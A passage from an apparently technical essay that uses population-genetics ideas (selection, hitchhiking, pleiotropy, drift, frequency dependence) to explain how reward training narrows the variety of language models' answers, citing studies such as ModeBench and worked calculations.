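The table shows how a reward model and an AI judge (a language model asked to compare two responses) treated different kinds of pairs. The reward model learned from combined ratings to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale.

| Raters' opinions | Reward model's average gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
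|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better response | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Disagreed | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The reward model's gap was somewhat smaller on disputed pairs, but still far from zero. Training on each rater's label separately made the gaps smaller without making them more informative. If a small gap indicated dispute, disputed pairs should have smaller gaps than agreed ones. For the single-score models, this held in only 40% to 49% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These identified disputed pairs in 58% to 65% of comparisons and were about as good as the single-score models at predicting which response people preferred.

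The earlier calculation for a 60/40 majority assumed that the reward model matches the raters' split exactly. If it exaggerates the majority, selection is stronger. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave the answer they preferred an average probability of 79%. If the model also gave 79% to one answer in an evenly divided pair, the optimum at β = 0.1 would favour that answer by more than 500,000 to 1.

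In nature, two variants can both persist if each does better in a different habitat and each habitat supplies its own share of the next generation. Raters with different tastes are like different habitats, but a single reward averages their preferences, so only one variant persists.

On ambiguous requests, the judge also favoured answers that covered several interpretations, giving them an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked what the user meant. Training on such scores would make a policy more likely to put every view into one answer, much as the chat model studied by Lake and colleagues did.

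### Reward errors as selection

The full reward formula in *Verbalized Sampling* includes a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between answers to the same prompt, but errors that differ between those answers remain. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so if it overrates an answer, it does so at every update.

When a reward model's error is fixed, training selects for whatever the reward model overrates, even if the error is no larger than random noise would be. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and a policy goes through 1,000 mirror-ascent updates with a step size of 0.1 and no KL penalty. If the reward model always scores A 0.1 points too high, the log odds of A over B rise by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the error instead changes randomly at each update, with a mean of zero and a standard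 deviation of 0.1, most of it cancels. The log odds then typically move by 0.1 × 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32 in either direction, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4.

Errors on individual texts matter less when a mode has many wordings, because some wordings score too high and others too low. An error tied to a feature shared by the whole mode does not average out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models rely too heavily on length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness, and traced these biases to the training data. When pairs were added in which the response with the biased feature was marked as worse, average miscalibration fell by 6.9%, so much of the bias probably remained.

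A learned reward can also score equally correct answers differently. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model scored well if it ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers was larger than the spread among the correct ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

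Even a reward model that passes this test can apply strong selection among correct answers. Suppose it scores the correct colours between 5.0 and 5.9 and every wrong answer 4.0. It passes because the gap of 1.0 between the wrong answers and the lowest-scoring correct colour exceeds the spread of 0.9 among the correct colours. But at β = 0.1, the probability ratio between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct colours is about 8,000 times larger at the KL-penalised optimum than in the reference model.

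The way developers collect preferences can contribute to such differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) encouraged raters to look for even minor differences between responses, so that they would avoid neutral ratings. Raters still disagreed, which left 22% of the samples with an overall preference of zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters see some pairs as ties but cannot mark them as such, the learned reward misrepresents the strength of their preferences.

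*Mysteries of mode collapse* describes an extreme case from OpenAI, in which researchers trained a policy too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, probably because the reward model scored weddings above other cheerful subjects. A cleaner test of the theory would train two copies of a policy on rewards with errors of the same size. Each text's error would stay fixed throughout one run but be redrawn at every update in the other. The copy trained with fixed errors should lose more variety, and separate runs with the same fixed errors should tend to converge on the same answers.

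### Hitchhiking

Selection can also spread features that earn no reward. When a favourable mutation first appears, it sits on one chromosome among whatever variants that chromosome carries. As its carriers multiply, the neighbouring variants spread with it, even if they make no difference to survival. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and the resulting loss of variation around the favoured gene a selective sweep. In a sexual population, recombination moves the mutation onto other chromosomes, so variants far from it usually escape the sweep. In an asexual population, the first carrier's whole genome spreads because there is no recombination to separate the mutation from the rest.

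A language model's answers to one prompt resemble the asexual case, because the reward applies to a whole answer. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a mathematics problem are correct. Numbered lists appear in 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so half of all answers contain them. After a verifier that ignores formatting removes the wrong answers, lists appear in 80% of those left, and pair diversity in formatting falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If formatting had been unrelated to correctness, this diversity would not have changed.

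With a perfect verifier, this kind of hitchhiking stops once all the answers are correct. But a learned reward still scores some good answers higher than others, so one text can gain nearly all the probability. Its formatting, opening words and character names then become fixed along with whatever earned the reward.

Evidence on style is mixed. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features, including headers, lists and phrases such as "delve into", in the outputs of several language models and in human text. In three of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model overused these features more on average. In the Mistral-7B pair, the average rose from 2.9 to 7.0 times the human frequency. None of the four differences was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not make the overuse worse, but four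 pairs with such variable results are weak evidence either way. The base models already overused many of the features, so reward training cannot be the only cause. The comparison also cannot separate features that raters liked from features that merely accompanied better answers.

### Spread to other prompts

Because prompts share parameters, rewarding a feature on one prompt could make it more common on others. The closest genetic parallel is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, so selection on one trait changes the others. Recombination can separate neighbouring genes, but not two effects of the same gene. In a language model, if one set of parameters makes lists more likely on every prompt, rewarding lists on some prompts will produce more of them on others.

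Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a simple model of this coupling. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log odds of the first answer on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, v affects all the problems, and λ is the strength of the coupling. If F_i is the push that training gives to problem i, then with step size η

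dz_i/dt = (η/N) × F_i + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems).

Each private parameter receives a 1/N share of the training, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. For a learned reward, the equation implies that a small bias, such as one towards lists, can matter more when it is the same on every prompt, because differences in quality that favour lists on some prompts and prose on others tend to cancel in the average. Under such a constant bias, the shared route changes the policy λ²N times as fast as the private one. With λ = 0.1, the two routes are equally fast at 100 prompts, and the shared route is 100 times faster at 10,000.

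Ding's own experiments instead rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and fairly uncertain starting policies, each problem usually ended up with its own answer when there were fewer than about 536 problems, but all of them usually ended up with the same answer when there were more.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to compare the sums of two sets of three digits. It often collapsed to giving one answer for every input. A version designed to cancel any push common to all inputs never collapsed, and restoring a shared push brought the collapse back. This is good causal evidence that coupling can spread a collapse between problems. It is only suggestive for preference training, because a majority-vote reward changes with the policy, so a small shared shift reinforces itself, whereas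 a fixed reward model's scores stay the same.

Training a language model on some prompts can also change its answers to others. Dierking and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to train models on one side of everyday dilemmas, yet the models' free-form answers moved to the same side. The view that spread was the one training favoured, so the experiment shows coupling between prompts but does not show that neutral features are carried along with favoured ones.

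A case from ChatGPT is closer to an incidental feature. The reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, such answers scored higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of audited datasets. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. But mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality, where the reward did not apply.

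The reward directly selected for mentions of goblins within the Nerdy personality, so only their spread to other answers resembles linkage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than its predecessor, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Some of the spread may therefore have come from imitation of earlier models' outputs, not only from shared parameters.

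*Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models with 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, to control what they learned before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then amplified one mode of the mixture and suppressed the others, which looks like a sweep across many prompts. But each mode combines several features, and the result does not show which of them increased the reward and which were merely carried along. Training on easy problems also improved performance on harder ones, so useful abilities spread between prompts.

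The most direct evidence from preference training comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, while best-of-16 sampling did not. Best-of-16 sampling changes no parameters, so selecting an output for one prompt cannot affect the outputs for another. They did not identify which shared features caused the effect.

Coupling between prompts is also far from complete. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, asked 100 times to name a US state, answered "California" 95 times and named only two states in all. With the paper's method, which asks for several answers at once with a probability for each, California appeared five times, among 20 states. Across several models, the method raised an embedding-based diversity score from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Answers that were rare when a model was asked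 for one at a time were therefore still available through a different prompt.

Most of that gain came from asking for several answers. Requests for a list without probabilities scored 18.3 for poems and 58.8 for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared list requests with and without probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage of the valid answers from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

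## Why the commonest of several equally good answers wins

A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, and under the replicator equation, two equally rewarded answers keep their initial ratio. Yet models trained with verifiers also come to produce fewer distinct correct answers. One cause is that softmax policy gradient multiplies each answer's update by an extra factor p_i, the answer's current probability. The more common of two equally good answers therefore gets larger updates as long as the policy still makes mistakes.

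### How a head start grows

As before, each answer has its own logit θ, which softmax policy gradient changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i(r_i − r̄) − p_j(r_j − r̄).

If both answers earn the same reward r, this simplifies to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = (p_i − p_j)(r − r̄).

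While the policy still gives some wrong answers, a correct answer's reward is above the average, so r − r̄ is positive and the probability of the more common correct answer grows relative to that of the other. The ratio between them stops changing only when every answer is correct. For two equally wrong answers, r − r̄ is negative, so their probabilities move closer together.

Biologists call this positive frequency dependence, which means that a type does better because it is common. For example, predators learn to avoid the warning pattern they meet most often on poisonous butterflies, so they attack butterflies with rare patterns more. In a language model, the advantage comes from the update rule, since the verifier rewards common and rare correct answers equally. The advantage doesn't depend on chance, because the equation uses exact averages instead of samples. But two correct answers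 that start out equally common stay that way until chance separates them.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If P is the total probability of a correct answer, the logits of the two correct answers grow at the rates p₁(1 − P) and p₂(1 − P). Dividing one rate by the other gives

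dθ₁/dθ₂ = p₁/p₂ = exp(θ₁ − θ₂),

which rearranges to exp(−θ₁)dθ₁ = exp(−θ₂)dθ₂. It follows that

exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂)

keeps its initial value throughout training. The sum of the three logits also stays constant, because the updates cancel out. These two facts fix the ratio at every level of accuracy. In the table, time is the step size multiplied by the number of updates.

| Ratio of the correct answers | Accuracy | Pair diversity among correct answers | Time |
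|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 6 |
| 3 to 1 | 96% | 0.38 | 20 |
| 5 to 1 | 99.1% | 0.28 | 73 |
| 10 to 1 | 99.8% | 0.17 | 335 |

Under the replicator equation, the first and third columns would never change. Here, most of the concentration happens after accuracy has nearly stopped rising. Going from a ratio of 3:1 to 10:1 adds less than four points of accuracy and takes about 15 times as long as everything before it. The ratio has no upper limit, but it eventually grows only as the square root of time, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

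GRPO speeds up the later part by dividing by the spread of the rewards. With very large groups, it reaches a ratio of 10 to 1 after 28 units of time instead of 335, at the same accuracy. With groups of eight, the gain is smaller because at 99.8% accuracy about 99% of groups contain no error and so provide no signal.

The starting accuracy also matters. If the correct answers start with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, their ratio is again 1.5 to 1, but it grows to 9 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 96%. If they start at 0.54 and 0.36, the ratio grows only to 1.75 to 1 by that point. The theory therefore predicts that, at equal final accuracy, a model will give less varied solutions to problems it rarely solved before training. Researchers could test this on existing models by grouping problems by the model's accuracy on them before training.

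Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a late loss of this general kind when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model was still making errors on its training problems, so the reward still provided a training signal. The result fits the theory but does not test it directly, because pass@256 does not show how the model divides its probability among correct solutions.

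### The objective or the update rule

Several papers from 2026 contain a version of this equation but give different causes for the concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives it for a policy that chooses once among outcomes, each with its own logit, and follows the exact gradient. The paper attributes collapse to maximising average reward and claims it is inevitable whatever the algorithm. Natural policy gradient is a counterexample, because it maximises the same average reward but keeps the ratio between tied answers fixed. The paper's abstract describes the log ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in reward. This is the replicator rule, and it implies no change for tied answers.

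The paper also argues that the outcome with the largest initial value of p_i(r_i − r̄) wins. This holds when the best answers are tied. When rewards differ, an inferior answer can lead for a while, but its advantage disappears once the average reward rises to match its own. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the most common of the tied best options keeps increasing its lead. Their options are patterns of behaviour that apply across many prompts, so a habit can benefit from a head start just as a single answer can.

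An experiment in the first paper shows the effect of a head start. An agent moved across a grid towards two end points with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Trained with GRPO, the agent reached both early on, but ended up going to the one with 35 routes almost every time, despite an entropy bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by how often the agent reached that end point, it kept going to both. This is good evidence that frequency drives the collapse, at least on a small grid.

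Lochab and colleagues place the cause in the training process, since the objective itself is indifferent between correct answers. They assume that there is no KL penalty and that all correct answers in a group receive the same score, A⁺. With groups of K samples and step size η, they find that the expected change in the log ratio per update is

ηKA⁺(p₁ − p₂).

This is the tie equation with A⁺ in place of r − r̄. Because A⁺ shrinks as errors disappear, the growth rate of the log ratio in the worked example falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.018 when the ratio is 3 to 1 and 0.0014 when it is 10 to 1. They conclude that the divergence speeds up as the gap widens, but that would require A⁺ to stay constant.

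d'Aliberti and colleagues also hold that a reward of 1 or 0 does not itself favour concentration. They prove that two training algorithms, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, follow the same average path for a given prompt, at different speeds. Dr.GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. Rescaling the scores of all correct answers together can therefore change how quickly a policy concentrates, but not how concentrated it is at a given accuracy.

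The evidence favours the update rule as the reason the most common of several equally rewarded answers wins. When rewards differ, the objective also contributes to the narrowing, because only the best answer maximises the average reward.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives another account, for training with a KL penalty. In its model, developers sample answers from the base model once and reward the correct ones. Common correct answers are more likely to appear in the sample, and each rewarded answer gains probability in proportion to what it had before. Proportional gains preserve the ratios between rewarded answers, although the paper treats both effects as causes of collapse. If answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 both double, their ratio stays at 1.5 to 1, and the paper's own measure of variety doesn't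 change. The only remaining risk is that the sample misses a rare answer by chance.

### From single texts to whole solutions

All these derivations give each competing answer its own logit, but a real solution can be worded in many ways. Suppose the correct solutions at 0.3 and 0.2 consist of 30 and 20 wordings, each with a probability of 0.01. If every wording had its own logit, all 50 would grow at the same rate, and the ratio between the two solutions would stay at 1.5 to 1. The more common solution can increase its lead only if raising the probability of one of its wordings also raises the others, which can happen because the wordings share parameters.

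Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that solutions using the same method respond alike to training. They define a strategy as a group of texts for which an update favouring one also favours the others. To see whether such groups match recognisable methods, they took correct solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had another model sort them by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions that used different methods, which had little effect on each other or suppressed each other. Treating a method as one competitor is therefore a reasonable simplification, at least in mathematics.

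Huang and colleagues attribute collapse to competition between these strategies. They prove that GRPO and two of its variants will very probably give one strategy almost all the probability for a prompt. The proof assumes a small learning rate, long answers and accuracy that stays above 0% and below 100%. In a second theorem, they argue that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to remain accurate across a test set, so continued concentration must eventually destroy accuracy.

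Under the one-prompt equation, accuracy only rises, and a policy that always repeats one correct solution is perfectly accurate. So if concentration damages accuracy, as Huang and colleagues believe it did in their training runs, the damage must come from something the equation leaves out, such as interference between prompts. Near-total concentration also fits poorly with the findings of Yu and colleagues, whose trained models kept at least 84% of their effective number of correct modes. But the two studies define modes differently, and Yu and colleagues may have stopped training earlier.

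### ModeBench

ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues presented in October 2026, can test these accounts because a program identifies the mode of each correct answer. It has five kinds of task. The table's last column gives the average number of modes the researchers had confirmed for the easiest test problems.

| Task | What the model must do | What counts as a mode | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
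| Graph colouring | Finish colouring a graph so that no neighbours match | The colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that finds a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229.4 |
| MathIR | Choose algebraic steps that solve an equation | The sequence of intermediate equations | 5.0 |
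| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each task with GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, using five random seeds for each combination. Each run made eight passes over 384 problems, with 16 answers per problem. Pair diversity among the correct answers to 128 new problems was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python factors problems in more than one way, but after Dr.GRPO it did so on as few as 22.

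Under GRPO and Dr.GRPO, average pair diversity fell by about 99% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 51% to 65% in the two larger models (one and three billion parameters). These averages include only problems that a model solved at least twice, so the set of problems can change during training. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement for graph colouring and PantryPlan with 64 new answers per problem, comparing the same problems before and after training. Diversity fell in all 30 Dr.GRPO runs.

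These results show that concentration is common when all correct answers earn the same reward. They are weaker evidence that the head start causes it, because random loss would also lower pair diversity. By the end of Dr.GRPO training on Python factors, Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated one program in all eight attempts at a problem, and that program was wrong on about two-thirds of the problems. Under the equation, a wrong answer always loses probability to the correct ones when a prompt is trained in isolation, so shared parameters or chance must have contributed.

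The claim that Dr.GRPO and MaxRL follow the same path also looks doubtful in practice. On a harder level of graph colouring, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 20% of problems within eight attempts after Dr.GRPO and 43% after MaxRL. Pair diversity was also higher after MaxRL, at 0.11 compared with 0.04. If both methods followed the same path, the more accurate policy should be the less varied one. The comparison isn't decisive, since the theorem applies to one prompt at a time and MaxRL gives hard problems relatively more weight.

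d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models without training them. They calculate the effective number of modes as 1/(1 − pair diversity), which gives common modes more weight than the entropy formula does. The averages ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all the graphs correctly at the third level of difficulty, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. Asking more often helped little. At the same level of Python factors, 512 attempts per problem produced an average of 1.34 modes out of roughly 355.

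These tests looked only at finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training caused the concentration. Part of it also came from the prompts. With a hint about the order of operations removed from MathIR, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one more mode per eight correct answers. The models also did not all settle on the same solutions. For every pair of models, four answers from each contained more modes than eight answers from one of them did on average. Different head starts or chance could explain this.

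### What carries over to learned rewards

ModeBench tests only verifiers. Exact ties are rare under a learned reward, but the factor p_i still favours common answers. By the general equation, an answer a tenth as common as another must exceed the average reward by ten times as much to keep pace with it.

A common answer can therefore extend its lead over a rarer one with a slightly higher reward. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1.0, answer B has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1.1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.52, so A's logit grows at 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 and B's at 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116. The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 1.5 to about 1.6, and starts to fall only when the zero-reward answers have dropped to about a fifth of the total probability. B wins if training lasts long enough, but in a short run A's higher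 starting probability can matter more than B's higher reward.

A KL penalty works against this narrowing, because the optimal policy under the penalty has the same ratio between tied answers as the reference model. But at β = 0.1, doubling the ratio between two tied answers lowers the fitness of the more common one by only 0.07 points relative to the other. While the policy still gives many poor answers, the advantage of starting out more common can easily outweigh such a small penalty.

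Basic DPO lacks this feedback loop because it trains on fixed pairs, so an answer that becomes more common does not appear in more of them. Each pair raises the chosen answer's logit and lowers the rejected answer's. The size of the change depends on how far the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has moved from the reference model's ratio, not on how common either answer currently is. Common answers may still be overrepresented in the pairs from the start. In Olmo 3's Instruct lineage, DPO removed much more variety than reinforcement learning did, so the feedback loop can explain little of the variety lost after SFT.

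## Random loss from small samples, and how to tell it from selection

On average, training gives a common answer an advantage over a rarer one, but favors neither of two equally good, equally common answers. However, training estimates averages from a small number of samples, and one of the two answers will usually appear in them more often. The update then makes that answer more common purely by chance. Biologists call this drift and can calculate how fast it removes variety and how strong selection must be to override it.

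### Drift in a finite population

The standard account is the Wright-Fisher model, named after Ronald Fisher and the geneticist Sewall Wright. Every generation has N members, and each new member copies the type of a parent drawn at random from the generation before. All types are equally fit. The model amounts to a bottleneck with N founders in every generation, so expected pair diversity shrinks each time by the factor

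1 − 1/N.

A population of ten loses half its pair diversity in about seven generations, and a population of a thousand in about 693.

When all types are neutral, no type's expected share changes, but one type eventually makes up the whole population. Each type's share is then either 0 or 1, so its expected share equals its chance of having taken over (fixation). A neutral type's chance of fixation therefore equals its starting share. With starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rarest type has a one-in-five chance of taking over.

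Selection changes these odds. Suppose two types start out equally common, and one leaves 1 + s offspring for every one that the other leaves. For small s, the fitter type takes over with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−Ns)).

In a population of a thousand, a fitness advantage of 0.0001 gives the fitter type a 52.5% chance of winning, hardly better than a coin flip. An advantage of 0.001 gives it a 73% chance, and 0.01 makes it almost certain to win. Drift outweighs selection when the fitness difference is well below 1/N, where N is the population size.

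Real populations usually lose variation faster than an ideal Wright-Fisher population of the same size, for example because a few members leave most of the offspring. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of the ideal population that would lose variation at the observed rate.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies the model to a body of text in which M newly generated words repeatedly replace a fraction α of the old ones. On average, a group of words keeps its share μ, but each replacement changes that share randomly, with variance α²μ(1 − μ)/M. When α is 1, this is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. Riis studied models that learn from published text, not reward training, but an idealised reward-training update has the same form.

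### Groups of samples as generations

Suppose each update draws G answers to a prompt and moves every answer's share a fraction η of the way towards its frequency in the sample. The sampled frequency of answer i has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/G, and the frequencies of answers i and j have covariance −p_i p_j/G. Rad and colleagues write both in one matrix,

(1/G) × (Diag(p) − ppᵀ),

and point out that it has the Wright-Fisher form. In this toy update, Σp² rises on average by the sum of the variances of the new shares, which is η²/G times the pair diversity. Each update therefore multiplies expected pair diversity by

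1 − η²/G,

and the effective population size is G/η².

| η | G | Effective population size | Pair diversity lost in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 80,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 800 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 64 | 6,400 | 14% |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | practically all |

Step size affects drift more than group size does. Making the steps ten times smaller slows drift as much as making the groups a hundred times larger.

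Few real runs make a thousand updates on one prompt. One language-model run by Lochab and colleagues made two passes over 10,000 problems, with eight answers per problem and 64 problems per update. At η = 0.1, drift on a single problem would remove only 0.25% of its pair diversity. For a habit shared by all the problems, drift over about 313 updates of 512 samples each would remove 0.6%. Even at η = 1, the losses would be 23% for the single problem and 46% for the shared habit. Drift can remove much variety in a run of this length only if single updates change the shares drastically. The fraction η is not the learning rate that developers set, but researchers could estimate it by measuring how far an answer's probability moves in one update.

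The toy update probably exaggerates drift at a given η. Rad and colleagues add Wright-Fisher noise directly to the shares, but in softmax policy gradient the noise first enters the logits. Turning logits into probabilities then scales each random change by the shares again, through the same factor that slows the growth of rare answers. The variance of the changes in share is a quarter of the toy update's for two equally common answers, and about 3% of it for answers at 90% and 10%.

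In GRPO, a group whose answers all earn the same reward causes no update, so it produces neither selection nor drift. With a perfect verifier and groups of eight answers, about 99% of groups cause an update when half the answers are correct. The share falls to 57% when 90% of answers are correct, and to 8% when 99% are.

A learned reward removes this brake, because it almost never gives two different texts the same score. Suppose two modes are equally good on average, but each sampled wording scores higher or lower at random. GRPO rescales even tiny differences to a standard size, so it keeps pushing the modes' shares up and down. If the shares move by η times the average push, pair diversity again falls by a fraction η²/G per update, even when every answer is good.

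Chance still decides only between modes with nearly equal rewards. If one mode has a lead of d in reward, a single update gives it a fitness advantage of about ηd. Drift outweighs selection when this is well below η²/G, or when d is well below

η/G.

At η = 0.1 and G = 8, that threshold is 0.0125. Even a 51/49 preference corresponds to a lead of 0.04, which gives the preferred mode about a 96% chance of displacing the other if both start out equally common. This calculation uses unrescaled rewards, and GRPO's rescaling would usually strengthen selection further.

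### Whether one answer must win

With a constant η, the toy update ends in fixation because every update removes the same fraction of the remaining pair diversity. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for a softmax policy that chooses among several correct answers and one wrong one, each with its own logit. According to its theorem, if there is no KL penalty and the steps are small enough, training ends, with probability 1, in a policy that always gives the same correct answer. The theorem covers both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic form of policy gradient.

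The proof has a gap for REINFORCE because it requires the odds of a trailing answer to shrink on average at every update, which doesn't always happen. Suppose two correct answers are tied and the step size is 0.1. After one of them is sampled, the odds of the first against the second move from 1 to either 1.105 or 0.905 with equal chances, so the average rises to 1.005. If no wrong answers remain, the logarithm of the odds behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game with limited stakes, so no answer wins permanently. One answer would hold nearly all the probability most of the time, which a user could hardly distinguish from collapse, but another would replace it after ever longer waits.

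The conclusion holds for GRPO with two correct answers, but drift is only part of the reason. GRPO updates the policy only while wrong answers still appear, and common correct answers have a systematic advantage during that same period. Chance may decide which correct answer becomes more common first, but this advantage then widens the gap.

A KL penalty opposes drift by pulling the shares back. Dang and colleagues show that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, equally good answers keep the proportions they had at the start. In the toy update, a forward-KL penalty replaces a fraction ηβ of the population with immigrants from the reference model at every step. Among equally good answers, the policy then keeps, on average, about

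2β / (2β + η/G)

of the reference model's pair diversity. At η = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 94% for β = 0.1 and 62% for β = 0.01. A penalty that is too weak to save a minority answer from a 60/40 preference can therefore protect tied answers from chance quite well.

Drift can also stop short of fixation if the steps shrink fast enough. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. Colours drawn early become more common and so more likely to be drawn again, but each new ball changes the proportions less because the urn keeps filling. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, expected pair diversity falls from 1/2 towards 1/3. The share of red settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

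The loss of variety depends on the sum of η²/G over all updates. With a constant η, the sum grows without limit and variety eventually disappears. In the urn, η shrinks roughly as one divided by the number of draws, so the sum stays finite. Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, but in this example one colour ends up with more than 99% of the balls only 2% of the time. Training with a constant step size concentrates much more reliably. Many developers lower the learning rate during training, which puts their runs between these two cases. If η falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 updates with groups of eight, the toy update loses 34% of its pair diversity, compared with 71% if η stays at 0.1.

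### Repeated runs as a test

To tell whether an answer won by chance, researchers need more than one run. They could train the same starting model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used for sampling. Under drift, different answers should win in different runs, and each answer's share of wins should roughly match its starting share. If the reward favours one answer, or one answer starts with a large enough share, the same answer should win almost every time.

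Agreement between runs does not rule out drift. If one of two answers starts with a share of 90%, drift alone will make two runs end on the same answer 82% of the time. A better test compares variety within runs with variety between them. Drift leaves every answer's expected share unchanged, and separate runs are independent, so two answers from different runs differ, on average, as often as two answers from the starting model did. This holds however little variety remains within each run. With starting shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that two answers differ falls from 0.62 to zero within a run but stays at 0.62 between runs. When selection or a head start decides the outcome, both chances fall. Geneticists make the same comparison between isolated populations of one species.

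Lochab and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 updates, using five random seeds for each set of starting shares.

| Starting shares among correct answers | Runs won by each answer |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 5, 0, 0 |
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 5, 0, 0 |

When the answers started out equally likely, chance determined which one won. But when one answer led another by 0.41 to 0.32, the leading answer won all five runs, which would happen only about 1% of the time under drift alone. In this simulation, chance mattered mainly when nothing else separated the answers. A language model's correct solutions rarely start out so evenly matched, which suggests that initial differences will usually determine the winner there too. However, the simulated policy had no shared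 parameters, and five runs per condition can reveal only large differences.

Researchers cannot tell from repeated runs of one starting model whether an answer wins because the reward scores it higher or because it was more common at the start, since either would favour the same answer every time. To find out, they could use SFT to make a different, equally good answer the most common one, then repeat the reward training. That answer should now win if starting frequency decided the outcome, but the original winner should recover if the reward scores it higher.

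### Agreement between companies' models

Comparing models from different companies is an informal version of the test. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that such models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Drift cannot have created this similarity, because chance events in separate training runs do not on average make the models more alike. The similarity must come from something the models have in common.

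That common factor could be training data rather than a reward. Companies train their base models on much of the same public text, which can make the same answers more likely in all of them from the start. Some also train on the outputs of other companies' models, so one model can learn to imitate another. Raters with similar tastes could produce the same agreement through selection. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know how similar the models were before preference training and whether that training made them more similar.

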